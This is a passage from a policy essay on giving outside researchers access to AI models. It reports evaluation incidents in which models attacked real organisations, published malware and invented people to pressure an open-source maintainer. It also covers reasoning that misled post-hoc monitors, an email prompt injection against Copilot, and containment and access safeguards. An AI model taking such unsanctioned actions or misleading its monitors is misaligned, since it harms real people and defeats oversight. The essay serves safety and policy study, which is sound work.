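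Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that six of 141,006 test runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. All six took place in or through test environments run by Irregular, the company behind the summary of RAND's study. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one run, Claude published a malicious program that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July, and the two victims it could reach hadn't noticed either. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

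The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on so that its tests would show what the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI's general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several of the actions came close to causing it.

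These testers were a leading developer, a specialist contractor and a government institute. All three would pass any sensible vetting process, so expertise and good intentions are not enough. A university department running the same tests with fewer security staff might do worse.

But the tests had features that most safety research doesn't need. They gave a capable model a target to attack, the means to run code, reduced safeguards and a route to the internet. The university group wants to know why a model refuses requests, and can find out by sending it text and recording its activations. If the group suppresses the model's recognition of tests and the model then writes attack code, that code is only text unless someone runs it. The group's study should be much safer than a cybersecurity test, even though it requires deeper access to the model.

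The incidents also support the case for examining models' internals. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude's written reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. Its researchers had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability tools gave weak evidence that what the model wrote didn't always match its internal state. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It has agreed to let METR investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

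### What testers now have to do

Anthropic's August post says the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed.
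- Let the model try to escape under close supervision before the main tests begin.
- Make sure that each task has a solution. In OpenAI's incident, 93 percent of the tasks that models discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.
- Tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what it supposedly can't do.
- Watch its reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop it if it goes outside the agreed limits.

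These precautions take staff time and money. They also rule out some research, since a sealed environment can't show how a model behaves on the real internet. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop dangerous runs, and AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access.

Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled those monitors too.

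An access law could require studies that let a model act on other systems to follow similar rules, and exempt studies that only read and measure. It would also have to specify who may suspend access after an incident and for how long. A developer needs to be able to stop a dangerous experiment immediately, but if it could also decide when access resumes, it could turn a short safety pause into a permanent refusal.

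### Harm from legitimate access and published findings

Some evaluators work with versions of a model that lack safety training or filters. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. The worry is reasonable, but criminals already get a lot of help from ordinary accounts. Hurel and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that a criminal used its programming tool, Claude Code, in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

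There is much less evidence about harm from published research. Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote their report with Google's support. They consulted 39 experts, including several who have argued for wider access, such as Klyman, Harrington and Vermeulen. The report rates the risk that someone bypasses a model's safeguards as high even with black-box access. But none of the real cases it uses to illustrate its risks involves a criminal who used an evaluator's findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few incidents and criminals have no reason to say where they got an idea.

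The same report describes a case in which research helped. In early 2025, outside researchers discovered that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Criminals who found the flaw would not have warned Microsoft, but the researchers did, and Microsoft fixed it before they published it.

### Structured access and remote experiments

Structured access addresses the theft objection most directly. The weights stay with the developer, which can record what researchers do and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The Copyright Office reached a similar compromise when it let outsiders log in to a university's collection but not take the files.

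Some interpretability researchers already work this way on open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, lets a researcher write an experiment on her laptop and send the code to a server that holds the model. The code can read or change the model's activations, and the server returns the results. A developer could run a similar service for a closed model, but it would have to be more careful about what the code sends back, since a program that can read everything inside a model might also be able to copy it out.

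A limit on outgoing data would help a great deal to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each taking up one byte. At 100 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 27 years to copy them all. A hundred thieves with separate accounts could do it in 100 days, so the limit has to apply to all researchers combined as well as to each one.

The university group could work within such a limit. Its main result, a table with one row for each of 20,000 conversations, would take up a few megabytes. But it couldn't export the raw activations, which would come to 40 terabytes if each conversation had 1,000 tokens and the model had 100 layers that each produced 20 kilobytes of activations per token. The group would have to analyze them on the developer's servers, which is inconvenient when researchers know what they are looking for and a more serious obstacle when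 they want to explore. Comparing the internals of two companies' models would also be difficult, because neither company would want its raw data on the other's machines.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, because someone could plant a hidden flaw or remove a safeguard. Their category covers both permanent changes to the weights and temporary changes to activations. Suppressing a pattern for one conversation is temporary. Even a permanent change would affect only the research if the server runs experiments on a copy of the model that no customer uses. The developer should therefore be able to allow this experiment without risking its product, provided it deletes the altered copy afterwards.

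Remote access doesn't stop the developer from watching the researcher's work. Secure enclaves might, because they use special hardware to run a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. In principle, this could protect the researcher's hypothesis as well as the developer's weights. Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves, for instance, need all parties to be online at the same time. A developer also has to pay for computing and for engineers to maintain the interface, and it may not have enough people with the right experience.

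### Secure rooms

A developer could instead invite researchers to a guarded room whose computers have no outside connection. This makes it hard to remove files and lets staff check who is using the computers. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use such rooms for sensitive documents.

A secure room does less to protect the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some techniques that improve AI systems. A visitor who spends a month in a developer's offices may see more of these than one who logs in remotely. A room away from the engineering teams would reduce this risk but also cut the visitor off from the people who could explain the system.

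Rooms also favour researchers who live nearby or have generous travel budgets. A large team can't easily work in one, and a group in another country would have to travel there to check the result.

### Vetting

Vetting helps screen out people who mean harm or can't keep data safe. A public body could check a researcher's identity, funding and employer, and inspect her university's security before approving anything. But Meta had approved the people who received LLaMA, and the Mythos group got access with help from someone who worked for a contractor. Vetting works better when approved researchers can't take a copy of the weights.

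Strict vetting could also exclude some of the people an access law is meant to help. Independent researchers have no university to vouch for them, and if the most sensitive access required a government security clearance, many foreign students and professors wouldn't qualify. Even ordinary checks can take a long time, as the Article 40 process has shown. A law could reduce the delay by requiring fewer checks for less dangerous access, so that a black-box study of job references wouldn't need the same checks as an experiment on a model that can find new software flaws.

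### Delayed publication

Delaying publication gives a developer time to fix a problem before criminals read about it. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its report three days later, although it was still trying to reach one of them. Before publishing its own report, AISI warned GitHub, the site where its worst incident happened. Both reports came out within about a week of the discovery, so a delay needn't be long.

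Delaying publication harms other researchers and the public, who go on using a flawed product without knowing it. If the developer decides when the problem is fixed, it can put off an embarrassing paper indefinitely. A fixed deadline, like the 30 business days in the EU's Code of Practice, limits the delay. A public body could extend the deadline when the developer shows that it is working on a repair that needs more time.

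Some findings stay dangerous however long researchers wait to publish them. If a group discovered an easy way to remove the safeguards from a widely downloaded open-weight model, the developer couldn't repair the copies that people already had. The group could publish the result but share the method only with vetted researchers who want to check the work. That would rule out fully open replication, and most readers would have to trust the few people who had seen the details. A finding about how a model recognises tests is much less useful to a criminal, so the group could probably publish the full method after a short delay.
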